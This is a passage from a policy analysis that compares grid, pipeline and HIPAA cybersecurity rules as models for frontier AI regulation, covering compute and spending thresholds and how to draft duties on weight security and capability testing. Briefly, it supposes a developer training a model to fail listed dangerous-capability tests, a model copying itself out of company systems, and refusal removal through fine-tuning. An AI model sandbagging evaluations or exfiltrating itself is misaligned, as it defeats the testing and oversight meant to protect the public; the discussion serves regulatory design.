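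The early standards had another loophole. For the most part, they applied to a critical site's computers only if the computers accepted dial-up connections or used a routable protocol, the type of networking the internet uses. Some utilities went back to older serial links, which put the equipment outside the rules. Switching to serial links closes some routes to an attacker, but it can also take away the remote monitoring that engineers use to spot trouble.

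The current criteria, in force since 2016, still reward such changes. Suppose a plant has four units of 500 megawatts each and one shared control system. Because that system controls 2,000 megawatts, it is medium impact. If the owner gives each unit a separate system, none controls more than 500 megawatts and all four are low impact. The owner then has much less compliance work, and an intruder who gets into one system can shut down only a quarter of the plant. People who design thresholds can't stop companies from adjusting to them, but they can look for thresholds that lead companies to make the public safer when they adjust.

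Even when criteria are numerical, people can disagree about what they apply to. Sahin, Sahin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who write, apply, audit or advise on the grid standards for *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations*. One complained that the definition of a "cyber asset" is about a page long and confuses people. Another said the whole industry argues about what "programmable" means.

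Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University and Aaron Clark-Ginsberg, a disaster researcher, studied how the industry and its regulators worked out these rules. Their paper, *Beyond regulatory capture*, argues that people developed expertise about the grid while they negotiated the standards, and that they brought different ideas of what counts as knowledge. In their view, the usual worry about regulatory capture, that rules end up serving the industry because it has the expertise, wrongly assumes that expertise exists before the politics begins. The serial links fit their account, since regulators learned how utilities would react to the connection test only after imposing it.

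Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg were not hostile to the standards. In *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks*, a talk on the same project, Clark-Ginsberg argued that regulations are imperfect but may improve how complex industries manage risk. Sahin and colleagues summarise a related study as finding that the standards reduced many cyber risks and gave the grid a baseline of security, though this finding is a judgement about how utilities prepare rather than a count of attacks prevented.

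TSA's directives bind only the operators it has notified, about 100 of the country's more than 3,000 pipeline companies. The number matches a 2007 statute that required TSA to review the security plans of the 100 most critical operators. Because TSA notifies operators by letter, there is little doubt about which companies have to comply. But under the earlier voluntary guidelines, TSA let operators decide which of their facilities were critical, and GAO found in 2018 that the operators of at least 34 of the top 100 pipeline systems had identified none. Grid regulators had also let companies judge whether their own assets were critical, and many companies across the two industries decided that theirs were not.

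### Compute, revenue, capability or a letter

HIPAA's method would suit frontier AI badly, because "anyone who trains a general-purpose model" would include students and thousands of small companies. The state AI laws work more like the grid standards. SB 53's main number is 10^26 arithmetic operations of training compute. For the standard type of language model, engineers estimate this with a short formula:

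C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes in training. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold. Suppose the developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. The total is then 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

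Compute is useful as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an official can check it against the developer's chips and cloud bills. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of early workshops on how to define frontier AI, added that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. They also expected companies to find creative ways of counting compute to stay below it. They compared this to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

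Mitch and colleagues would use compute to sort developers into tiers, much as NERC sorts equipment. A developer above 10^26 operations would need a security plan good enough to stop a hostile state, along with regular audits and simulated break-ins by government testers. A developer between 10^23 and 10^26 would need a baseline set of controls and a yearly audit. A developer below 10^23 would register its models, meet baseline standards and certify its own compliance. The numbers are illustrative, and a board could change them. The lowest tier has no stated minimum, so read literally, it would require students to register models they build for coursework.

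SB 53 also sets a revenue threshold, which is easy to check and spares start-ups the heavier duties. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing has no revenue, whatever its models can do.

A capability trigger would be the most direct. The law would apply to any model that could, for example, give expert help with a biological weapon. But someone has to test for that capability, and usually only the developer can do so early enough. A developer that becomes subject to regulation by finding a dangerous capability has a reason not to look for one, much like the utilities that NERC asked to list their own critical assets.

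An official could instead designate developers, as TSA does with pipeline operators. This method can reach a company that no formula anticipated, and companies cannot easily game it. But it depends on officials who know which developers exist and can judge their models, and the states have few such officials. An official could also use the power to punish a company for its politics, so the law should at least require published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal.

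### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers the most developed alternative to the compute threshold. It proposes that the law cover companies based on their own characteristics rather than those of any one model. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

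They argue partly that training compute is a poor and worsening guide to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Its gains in mathematics and coding came largely from reinforcement learning and from extra computing while answering, which a training threshold does not count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models in those subjects and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

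Compute is also getting harder to count. Developers now use models to generate training data, and legislators would have to decide whether that computing belongs in the total, along with the computing from training runs that fail and restart from an earlier point. They would also have to decide whether to cover a new model whose own training used little compute if an AI system above the threshold invented its more efficient design. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions can be answered, but that different states may answer them differently.

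Ball and Ramakrishnan's better argument is that rules applying to one model at a time don't address risks that no single model creates. A developer might fail to guard a secret training method, miss a saboteur on its staff or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. Two models that are harmless separately might also be dangerous together, such as a highly capable agent that knows little biology and a weaker model trained on sensitive biological data. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because their products change quickly and one bad process can suddenly make a safe product risky.

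A company could try to stay under $1 billion by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, the split would be obvious. Their definition of the spending that counts is weaker, because it refers to models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". Lawyers could dispute that phrase for as long as utilities have disputed the word "programmable".

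The main objection is that a rule that covers only big spenders would miss dangerous models from other developers. As methods improve, a company well behind the frontier may be able to build a model that helps people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this. They say the largest developers would still need their own rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear at those companies first, but admit they have no very good answer for the rest. So their proposal is a good way to cover the leading companies, but it can't be the whole coverage rule.

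### Most Claude models fell below the line

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than the 10^26 threshold, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported his statement in December. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the count includes reinforcement learning and other later training. A commenter there pointed out that "most" does not rule out the strongest models having used more.

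SB 53 would still cover Anthropic if even one of its models exceeded the threshold. But the passages of the law that Kodama and Chen quote apply the safety framework and incident reports only to the company's "frontier models", meaning those trained using more than 10^26 operations. The law would therefore not require Anthropic to report a critical safety incident involving a Claude model below the threshold, even if that model were among the most capable in the world.

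According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly said that relying on the threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, the figure the EU already uses. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

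The disclosure also raises a problem for RAND's tiers, because most of the year's Claude models would fall in the middle tier, which requires baseline controls but not protection against a hostile state. The compute threshold compares badly with the grid's 1,500-megawatt criterion. A power plant that splits its control system to stay below the criterion becomes harder for an attacker to shut down, but a developer that stays below 10^26 operations by training more efficiently may have an equally dangerous model and fewer duties.

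Lowering the compute threshold brings in more companies. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, raised this objection in October to a draft federal bill written by Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks has a point about thresholds based on compute alone, but adding a condition based on company size would address much of his concern.

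Another option is to measure the model directly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan considered it as a way for laboratories to pace their own progress, not as a legal trigger. A legal trigger based on pretraining loss would have the familiar weakness of leaving out whatever the model gains from reinforcement learning.

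### Three invented developers

Harrow is an established company with $6 billion in annual revenue and $4 billion in research spending. Its largest model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, but most customers use a cheaper one that took 6 × 10^25.

Tarn has no product and no revenue. It spends $1.4 billion a year of its investors' money on research. Its only model, trained with 7 × 10^25 operations, is as good as Harrow's best model at breaking into computer networks.

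Quill has twelve employees and a budget of $5 million. It downloaded an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer had published for anyone to use. The developer had used 6 × 10^25 operations to train it. Quill used another 10^24 to make the model better at laboratory biology and to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

| Coverage rule | Harrow | Tarn | Quill |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations (SB 53, basic duties) | Yes, but the model-specific duties reach only its largest model | No | No |
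| The same, plus revenue above $500 million (SB 53, stricter duties) | Yes, with the same limit | No | No |
| More than 10^25 operations | Yes, both models | Yes | Only if the original developer's compute counts |
| More than $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dangerous capability | Yes, if a test finds one | Yes, if someone tests the model | Yes, if someone tests the model |
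| Designation by an official | Yes | Probably | Only if the official hears of it |

SB 53 would cover Harrow but not Tarn or Quill. A law that applied to any company spending more than $1 billion on research, and to all its advanced models, would also cover Tarn and would close the gap for Harrow's cheaper model. It would exempt most of the start-ups that Sacks worries about. A limited power of designation could cover a company like Tarn that spent slightly less. Quill illustrates the objection to company-based regulation, and no threshold in the table deals with it well.

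### Contractors, cloud hosts and modified models

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it protects its unreleased model weights, but it doesn't require the same of a contractor or cloud host that holds a copy. A thief will target whichever copy is easiest to steal. The business associate rule could apply here almost unchanged. Anyone who holds a covered developer's unpublished weights should have to protect them to the same standard as the developer, both by contract and directly by law. The rule should not cover firms that only label training data or run tests through an ordinary customer account, because they never hold the weights and don't need the same security.

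OCR's treatment of encrypted records is a useful precedent for regulating cloud hosts. A host without the key can't read a model's encrypted weights, but it still controls the building, staff and machines. It shouldn't be held responsible for how the model behaves, because it has no way to judge that.

Cloud hosts could also help a regulator find developers like Tarn. Toner and Fist suggested know-your-customer rules for users of very large amounts of computing, similar to banks' identity checks. They warned that burdensome requirements could push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, which would make them harder for officials to find. A short report on the few largest customers would probably be worth that risk.

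The business associate rule fails for open-weight models because it relies on a hospital choosing its billing firm and being able to insist on a contract. Quill downloaded its model without asking anyone, so the model's developer had no chance to require one. The European Commission's guidelines treat a modifier as the provider of a new model if, as a rule of thumb, it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Quill used one-sixtieth, which is below that threshold. A lower threshold would cover thousands of harmless modifiers and could still miss those who remove a model's refusals, since that takes very little compute.

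It is more practical to place the duty on the original developer, before it publishes the weights. The law could require the developer to find out what a small team could make the model do with modest further training, and to consider the findings when deciding whether to publish. This would not affect weights already in circulation or developers abroad that ignore American law.

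## Choosing between general headings and specific requirements

A law that covers AI developers can state their duties in specific or general terms. Legislators face the same choice when they regulate driving. They can set a limit of 70 miles an hour, or they can require people to drive at a reasonable speed. The numerical limit is easy to enforce, but it is too high in fog and needlessly low on an empty road. The "reasonable" standard suits every road, but drivers and police may disagree about what it means. Montana relied on a rule of this kind for daytime driving from 1995 until 1998, when the state's Supreme Court struck it down because drivers could not tell what it prohibited.

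Security rules take three forms. A general heading names a subject or goal, such as access control, and leaves the method to the company. A specific requirement states the measure, the deadline or the technical setting. An outcome-based requirement states a result, such as keeping fuel flowing while the office network is down, and lets the company choose how to achieve it.

### Inside the HIPAA Security Rule

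The HIPAA Security Rule groups most of its duties under three headings. Administrative safeguards concern management, such as assessing risks and training staff. Physical safeguards protect buildings, workstations and storage devices. Technical safeguards are controls in the computer systems. eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, the government's online text of the rule, has 18 standards under these headings, most of them one sentence long.

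Twelve of the 18 standards have more detailed "implementation specifications", 36 in all. The rule labels 14 of these "required" and 22 "addressable". The access control standard, for example, requires organisations to let only authorised people and programs into systems that hold health data. It has two required specifications (a unique identity for each user and a way to reach records in an emergency) and two addressable ones (automatic logoff and encryption).

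An organisation must carry out every required specification. For an addressable one, it must assess whether the measure is reasonable and appropriate in its own circumstances, and adopt it if so. Otherwise, it must write down why not and adopt an equivalent measure if that equivalent is reasonable and appropriate. For instance, automatic logoff could lock a surgeon out of a patient's record during an operation. The hospital could leave that screen unlocked, record its reasons and restrict who can enter the room instead.

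An organisation must weigh its size, complexity and capabilities, its existing technology, the cost, and the likelihood and seriousness of the risks when choosing its measures. This flexibility allows the same rule to apply to a dental practice and a national insurer. When the government issued the rule in 2003, it warned that cost alone would not excuse poor security, but it did not say how much security was enough.

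Six standards have no specifications. One of them requires organisations to verify that people seeking access are who they claim to be, but does not specify how. The rule therefore covered authentication without mentioning a second proof of identity, which Change Healthcare's portal lacked.

### MD Anderson and the word "mechanism"

The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center lost three unencrypted devices in 2012 and 2013. According to *Fifth Circuit Vacates HHS OCR Penalty Data Breach*, a summary by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, someone stole a faculty member's laptop with data on 29,021 people, a trainee lost a USB drive with data on more than 2,000, and a visiting researcher lost another with data on nearly 3,600. The hospital had not finished encrypting its devices, although its policies had called for encryption since 2006 and its risk assessments had rated unencrypted devices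 as a high risk.

OCR imposed a penalty of $4,348,000. According to TeachPrivacy, a training company's blog, $1.348 million of this was for breaking the encryption specification. The rest was for disclosing patients' data. OCR and the party it penalized disagreed about what the encryption specification required.

The specification reads: "Implement a mechanism to encrypt and decrypt electronic protected health information." OCR took this to mean that the lost devices should have been encrypted. MD Anderson replied that it did have a mechanism. It made employees sign an agreement to encrypt patients' data, according to Mondaq's *Perfection Not Required*, and gave them an encryption tool and training in how to use it.

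In January 2021 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out the hospital's penalty. WilmerHale's *Fifth Circuit Issues Landmark HIPAA Decision That Will Impact Future OCR Investigations* (2021) called the ruling a landmark. The judges reasoned that the rule required "a mechanism", not "bulletproof protection" for every device. If the department had wanted every device encrypted, it could have written a rule that required it.

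The wording of the encryption rule was one of four independent grounds for the decision listed in Justia's *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021). The others were OCR's reading of the ban on disclosures, its failure to treat similar organisations alike, and the size of the penalty. After the hospital went to court, the government conceded that it could not defend a penalty above $450,000. IAPP's *Why this case doesn't mean game over for HIPAA data security enforcement*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, considers one of the four grounds clearly wrong and another right, and argues that OCR can still enforce the rule.

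The encryption specification was badly drafted for both sides. It named a measure without stating which devices the measure had to cover, so the hospital could claim to have complied and OCR could not prove otherwise. OCR might have been better served by the same rule's broader duty to reduce risks to "a reasonable and appropriate level". A hospital that had itself rated unencrypted devices as a high risk would have struggled to show that leaving them unencrypted was reasonable.

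### The proposal to end the addressable category

In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), OCR's parent department, proposed to rewrite the rule. Its *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) would abolish the distinction between required and addressable specifications. HHS said that many organisations had treated "addressable" as "optional", and that the rule let them choose only how to meet a specification, not whether to meet it. The rule's existing text is more permissive than that, because it lets an organisation adopt neither the measure nor an equivalent if it can justify both decisions. HHS acknowledged that the change would make the rule less flexible.

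Under the proposal, an organisation would have to encrypt health data, with limited exceptions, and would no longer need to analyse whether encryption was reasonable. Most software now has encryption built in, so HHS thought nearly everyone should be using it already. HHS also cited court decisions as a reason for the rewrite. It proposed to define "implement" to mean that a measure is in use and working throughout the organisation, so a signed promise to encrypt would not be enough.

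Other duties would have specific schedules or deadlines. Organisations would have to scan their systems for weaknesses every six months, have testers try to break in every year, and write plans for restoring critical systems within 72 hours. They would also have to keep an inventory of their equipment and a map of their networks. HHS argued that the existing duty to assess risks already implied an inventory, since a hospital cannot assess the risks to equipment it doesn't know it has. It estimated that the whole package would cost about $9 billion in the first year. Small practices would still have some choice, such as moving their records to a cloud service instead of hiring technical staff.

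Two of the most technical duties nevertheless stayed vague. Encryption would have to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards", and passwords would have to follow "current authoritative source recommendations". The EHR Association, a trade group for makers of health record software, objected in a post, *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), that HHS had not named the sources, leaving companies to guess what compliance meant. The group understood why HHS wanted a rule that did not depend on one technology, but it pointed out that HHS's guidance on reporting breaches has long cited particular publications of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency.

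The trade group would prefer HHS to cite a set of health care security practices that HHS produces with industry under a 2015 law. But the group says that the main publications in that set date from 2023 and that the programme has issued nothing new since 2024. A rule that cited them today would tie hospitals to three-year-old advice. Naming a source gives companies certainty only as long as someone keeps the source up to date. Copying the details into the rule would not make them easier to update, because HIPAA allows HHS to change a given standard at most once every 12 months.

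The proposal may not take effect for a long time, if at all. The EHR Association reported in September 2026 that HHS had removed the final rule from its current regulatory agenda, delaying it until at least July 2027. The association would be content with a new proposal instead. According to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* page, the existing rule stays in force while the rulemaking is under way.

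### Deadlines and evidence on the grid

NERC's standards are much more specific. CIP-007, which covers the security of individual systems, requires a utility to check for new security patches for its high-impact and medium-impact systems at least once every 35 calendar days. Within 35 days of the check, the utility must install each patch that applies or write a dated plan to reduce the risk another way. The standard also gives examples of acceptable evidence, such as dated records of each check and reports from the software that installs patches.

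Suppose a utility checks for patches on 1 March and a supplier releases an urgent one the next day. The utility does not have to check again until 5 April, and it can wait until 10 May to install the patch, 69 days after the release. An auditor can confirm this from the dates and would pass the utility. The same auditor would have to fault a utility that installed every patch within a day but once let 36 days pass between checks.

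Utilities objected that every small lapse counted as a violation. To address this, NERC added a phrase to 17 requirements when it drafted version 5 of the CIP standards. Utilities would have to carry out those requirements in a manner that "identifies, assesses, and corrects" deficiencies. The hope was that auditors would look at whether a utility found and fixed its own mistakes instead of counting each one.

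FERC approved version 5 in November 2013 but told NERC to remove the phrase "identify, assess, and correct" or replace it with clearer language. The commissioners found the phrase too vague to enforce consistently. It set no deadline for finding or correcting a deficiency, and it did not specify whether a lapse that the utility later corrected counted as a violation. NERC removed the phrase, and FERC approved the revised standards in January 2016.

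NERC kept the idea behind the phrase but moved it into enforcement policy, so its staff can treat a minor lapse leniently if the utility has already fixed it. This was a better place for it because a utility can still read the standard and know what it must do. An AI law could do the same by setting precise duties and giving the enforcer discretion to overlook trivial breaches.

### From measures to outcomes in the pipeline directives

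TSA changed its approach to pipelines within a year. Its second directive, issued in July 2021, prescribed specific defences and deadlines. TSA wrote it in a hurry after the Colonial attack, and operators complained that many of the measures suited office computers better than the equipment that runs pumps and valves. An office laptop can restart overnight to install a patch, but restarting a control system may mean stopping the pipeline.

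In July 2022 TSA replaced most of these measures with required outcomes. Operators had to separate their office and control networks so that the pipeline could keep running if intruders got into the office network. They also had to control access to critical systems, watch for intrusions and reduce the risk from unpatched software. Each operator had to write a plan for achieving these outcomes and get TSA's approval for it. TSA could then inspect whether the operator was following that plan.

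TSA called the new approach "performance-based". Jim Dempsey, who teaches cybersecurity law at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to the label in an October 2022 essay on Lawfare, arguing that a requirement is not a performance standard if nobody can measure the outcome. A limit on the pollution from a chimney is a performance standard, because an inspector can measure the pollution with an instrument in the chimney. No comparable instrument can show that a network keeps out unauthorised users, and an operator that has detected no intruders may have missed them.

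The objection is fair for access control and monitoring but weaker for network separation. An operator can measure separation by disconnecting its office network for an afternoon and seeing whether fuel still flows. This test is directly relevant to what went wrong at Colonial, which shut its pipeline after an attack on its business computers. A regulator who requires an outcome should be able to describe a test of this kind, because without one the outcome is no more specific than a general heading.

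Where no test exists for a broad outcome, oversight relies mostly on the approved plan, which turns the outcome into specific commitments that suit the operator's equipment and that an inspector can check. But the quality of those commitments depends on the judgment of the official who approved them.

### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for starting AI regulation with general duties, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level. It calls these duties "principles", which include outcome-based requirements, and calls specific requirements "rules". Under its plan, regulators and independent experts would closely monitor developers' compliance, the government would urgently build its own expertise, and the law would probably become more specific over time. The paper bases its argument on seven premises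 and accepts that, if some of them are wrong, a law with more rules might be better.

Two of the premises are that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and changing quickly, and that many safety practices are still new. A law that prescribed today's methods could soon be out of date and might not reduce the risk even now. The history of the Orange Book supports this worry. But ignorance can also justify a firm rule. A legislature that can't tell how dangerous the next model will be can still require a month of outside testing before its release.

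Schuett and colleagues also argue that developers are best placed to invent safety practices. Developers employ many of the leading researchers, pay them well and can give them unrestricted access to the models. OpenAI, for instance, developed a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. A company that must follow a prescribed method has little reason to look for a better one. This is plausible, but a company free to choose its method may look for the cheapest one that seems acceptable.

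The fourth premise is that developers' interests differ from the public's, because competition pushes them to invest too little in safety. Schuett and colleagues admit that this could count for or against rules. Companies may interpret a principle to suit themselves, but they may also exploit gaps in a rule. They give the example of Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during the test. They conclude that developers need close supervision under either approach.

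This approach then depends on the supervisor. It assumes that regulators know too little about AI to write detailed rules, but know enough, or soon will, to judge whether a developer's practices are adequate. These assumptions are hard to reconcile. Judging a plan is usually easier than writing one, but noticing what it leaves out can take almost as much knowledge as writing it. State attorneys general do not yet have staff with that knowledge. Schuett and colleagues suggest bringing in independent specialists and perhaps stationing regulators permanently in developers' offices, which would be practical with so few companies.

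Their last premise is that developers can cope with legal uncertainty because they are few and rich. This is true of Google and OpenAI but will become less true as smaller companies cross the compute threshold. Uncertainty also harms the regulator. In the MD Anderson case, OCR and a wealthy hospital disagreed about an unclear phrase, the judges preferred the hospital's reading, and OCR collected nothing.

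Making the law more specific later is the step most at risk. HIPAA began with general duties in 2003, and HHS is still trying to tighten them. American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge. It began with detailed rules and became more flexible from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome without preventing the Three Mile Island accident. Nuclear regulators could start with detailed rules because the military had developed the technology, so the government knew more about it than industry did. AI regulators do not have that advantage. If they start with general duties, the statute should at least set dates by which they must decide whether to replace each duty with a more specific requirement.

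Schuett and colleagues would make some duties more specific than others. They would make reporting duties specific from the start, because officials already know what information to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. They place the protection of model weights in the middle, because national security agencies know a lot about skilled attackers, but attacks aimed specifically at AI systems are less well understood. They would keep the duty to test for dangerous capabilities general, because drawing out everything a model can do is still "more art than science" and the best technique varies between models.

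### What the AI laws specify

California's SB 53 consists largely of general headings. A large developer's safety framework must address each subject the law lists, but the developer decides what to say about it. The passage on weight security, quoted by Kodama and Chen, requires a developer to describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. It does not require those practices to be adequate. HIPAA is stricter on this point because it requires reasonable and appropriate protection.

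The law gets its force from a separate provision, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks or face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Customers and journalists may press developers to be precise, but the penalty gives developers a reason to be vague. If a developer promises that two people will approve every transfer of its model weights, investigators can check whether they did, whereas a promise of "industry-leading safeguards" gives investigators nothing to check.

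An earlier California bill, SB 1047, did set a standard of adequacy. It would have required "administrative, technical, and physical" protections, the same three headings as HIPAA. These had to be "appropriate in light of the risks", including the risk from sophisticated attackers. The bill did not require companies to keep out every intruder, which some critics complained, perhaps rightly, is impossible when the intruder is patient and skilled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for other reasons.

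The EU Code of Practice uses all three forms. Its security goal is an outcome. Each company that signs must name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. A model that copies itself out of the company's systems counts as an insider. The requirement to adopt "appropriate" measures to meet the goal is a general heading. For testing, the Code recommends a specific minimum of 20 working days' access to a model before its release. Mitch and colleagues also favour a mix of prescribed measures and outcomes in their government-run scheme.

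### Drafting two duties

Draft wording makes the differences between the three forms clearer. Suppose a legislature wants Harrow, the large fictional developer from the previous section, to protect its model weights and test its models for dangerous capabilities. The numbers in these drafts are illustrative.

**Duty 1: protecting model weights**

| Form | Draft wording | What an inspector could check | How Harrow could comply without making anyone safer |
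|---|---|---|---|
| General heading | A developer shall maintain reasonable safeguards against theft of its model weights. | Whether Harrow has a security policy, people to carry it out and safeguards that experts would call reasonable | Write a good policy, train everyone in it and still let hundreds of researchers copy the weights |
| Outcome | A skilled team with $2 million, six months and one ordinary employee's login shall be unable to copy the weights. | Whether such a team succeeds when the regulator hires one | Find out when the test will happen and add extra monitoring for those six months |
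| Specific requirement | A developer shall let no more than 30 named people read the full weights, have two of them approve every copy, and limit data leaving the storage servers to 5 gigabytes a day. | The access list, the approval records and the transfer logs | Obey the limits for the full weights but keep a compressed copy, nearly as capable, on an ordinary server |

The required outcome has to specify an attacker, because an inspector could not judge compliance with a ban on theft until a theft had occurred. If the hired team gets the weights, Harrow clearly has a problem, but if it fails, the inspector learns only that those people could not do it with that budget, which is far smaller than a hostile government's.

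The limit on outgoing data shows how a specific requirement can work well and then weaken. Model weights are large files, so a thief who can remove only a little each day needs a long time and may get caught. Anthropic has described using limits of this kind. The time needed is:

T = (N × b) / L

Here N is the number of weights, b is the number of bytes per weight, and L is the daily limit. If Harrow's model has 500 billion weights at two bytes each, the file is 1,000 gigabytes, and at 5 gigabytes a day a thief needs 200 days. If the thief first compresses the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, the file shrinks to 250 gigabytes and the theft takes 50 days. Better compression would shorten the time further without any change to the limit in the law.

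The limit also covers only storage servers. The servers that answer customers' questions hold working copies of the weights, and they may need to send out far more than 5 gigabytes of text a day. If the law covered them, Harrow would have to ask for an exemption. A sensible thief would target these servers first, with or without an exemption.

**Duty 2: testing for dangerous capabilities**

| Form | Draft wording | What an inspector could check | How Harrow could comply without making anyone safer |
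|---|---|---|---|
| General heading | A developer shall test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release. | Whether Harrow ran tests and wrote a report | Ask the model a few dangerous questions, record that it refused and call the risk low |
| Outcome | An independent team with full access and 20 working days shall be unable to make the model perform any listed task that the developer reported it could not perform. | Whether the team's results contradict Harrow's report | Report that the model might be able to do everything on the list, so that no result can contradict the report |
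| Specific requirement | A developer shall attempt each of the regulator's 100 listed tasks 60 times, using a version of the model that does not refuse, and report every success. | The test records, and the results of a sample that the inspector runs again | Train the model to fail the listed tasks but leave it able to do similar ones |

The specific version requires a model that doesn't refuse because a refusal shows only that one safeguard worked on one occasion. A user may find a way round it, and a thief with the weights can remove it. The number of attempts matters because a model may succeed only occasionally. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is:

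(1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time could be dangerous if someone keeps trying. Testers would miss the capability 95 percent of the time with one attempt, about 60 percent with ten (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), and about 5 percent with 60 (0.95^60 ≈ 0.05). Under the general heading, Harrow could make one attempt at each task and truthfully report that it had tested the model.

Giving the model more attempts doesn't help if the list contains the wrong tasks or Harrow has trained the model to fail them. A regulator could reduce the second problem by publishing the types of task and keeping the actual tasks secret, as examiners do. Developers would then be less able to predict their models' results, but Harrow should be able to accept this because its duty is to run the tests and report the results.

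The outcome version checks how well Harrow tests its model without prescribing a method, but Harrow can protect itself by reporting too much. The law could discourage this by requiring stronger safeguards, or a later release, for every dangerous capability that a developer reports. Harrow would then lose money if it exaggerated what its model could do, and the outside team might contradict it if it understated the model's capabilities.

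Weight security and capability testing therefore need different mixes of general and specific requirements. Specialists know a lot about preventing theft, so a law can prescribe a short list of basic measures for protecting weights and add an attack test to check whether they work together. Specialists know less about testing for dangerous capabilities, so the law should rely mainly on the outside team and specify only what developers must record, such as the number of attempts and whether the model could refuse.

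Each duty also needs a general heading behind it to cover evasions nobody foresaw. An inspector who found Harrow's compressed copy on an ordinary server could then object to it even though it broke none of the numerical limits. Because of MD Anderson, the drafter should word that general duty to require reasonable safeguards for every copy of the weights, wherever Harrow keeps it. A duty to have "a mechanism" for protecting weights would let Harrow defend itself by pointing to the well-guarded original.

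## Deciding who writes and revises the rules

A limit of 5 gigabytes a day on data leaving a developer's servers would weaken as compression improved. If a law sets such a limit, someone needs to notice when it has weakened and have the power to change it. A federal agency does this for hospitals and pipelines. On the power grid, utilities draft and vote on their own rules, and a federal commission decides whether to make them binding.

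### Agencies that write the rules themselves

HHS writes the HIPAA rules through notice and comment, the usual federal process. It publishes a draft with its reasons and a cost estimate, and anyone can comment, usually for about 60 days. The department must respond to significant objections before it issues a final rule, which opponents can challenge in court. Taxpayers fund the work. A patient has the same right to comment as a national insurer, though the insurer can afford more lawyers. The main drawback is delay, as with HHS's unfinished rewrite of the Security Rule.

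An agency that takes a shortcut in making a rule can lose the rule. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees drinking water, issued a memorandum telling states to check water utilities' cybersecurity during routine inspections. Opponents argued in court that EPA had skipped the required procedure and exceeded its powers, and EPA withdrew the memorandum that October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026).

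TSA's emergency power lets it skip the public comment stage. Its taxpayer-funded staff write a directive that normally lasts a year, and TSA must then renew it, change it or let it lapse. TSA switched to required outcomes in 2022, when one of these directives was expiring. Pipeline operators can lobby TSA before a renewal, but TSA doesn't have to publish an answer to their objections.

### How a grid standard becomes binding

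The grid procedure gives the industry much more control. NERC's *Potential Options for Transforming the Reliability Standards Development Framework* (2025), a review by a task force drawn mostly from utilities and other power companies, sets out the steps:

1. Anyone can request a new standard or a change to an existing one. NERC's Standards Committee, which the industry elects, can accept the request, reject it or return it for more work. If the committee accepts it, NERC publishes it for 30 days of comment.
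2. The committee appoints a drafting team, mostly specialists from the industry. The team revises the request and, with the committee's permission, writes the standard.
3. NERC publishes the draft for at least 45 days of comment. Companies and other eligible voters have the first 30 days to join the pool that will vote on it, and they vote in the last ten.
4. The draft passes if at least 75 percent of the pool responds and two-thirds of the weighted vote is in favour. If it fails, the team usually revises it and tries again, sometimes several times.
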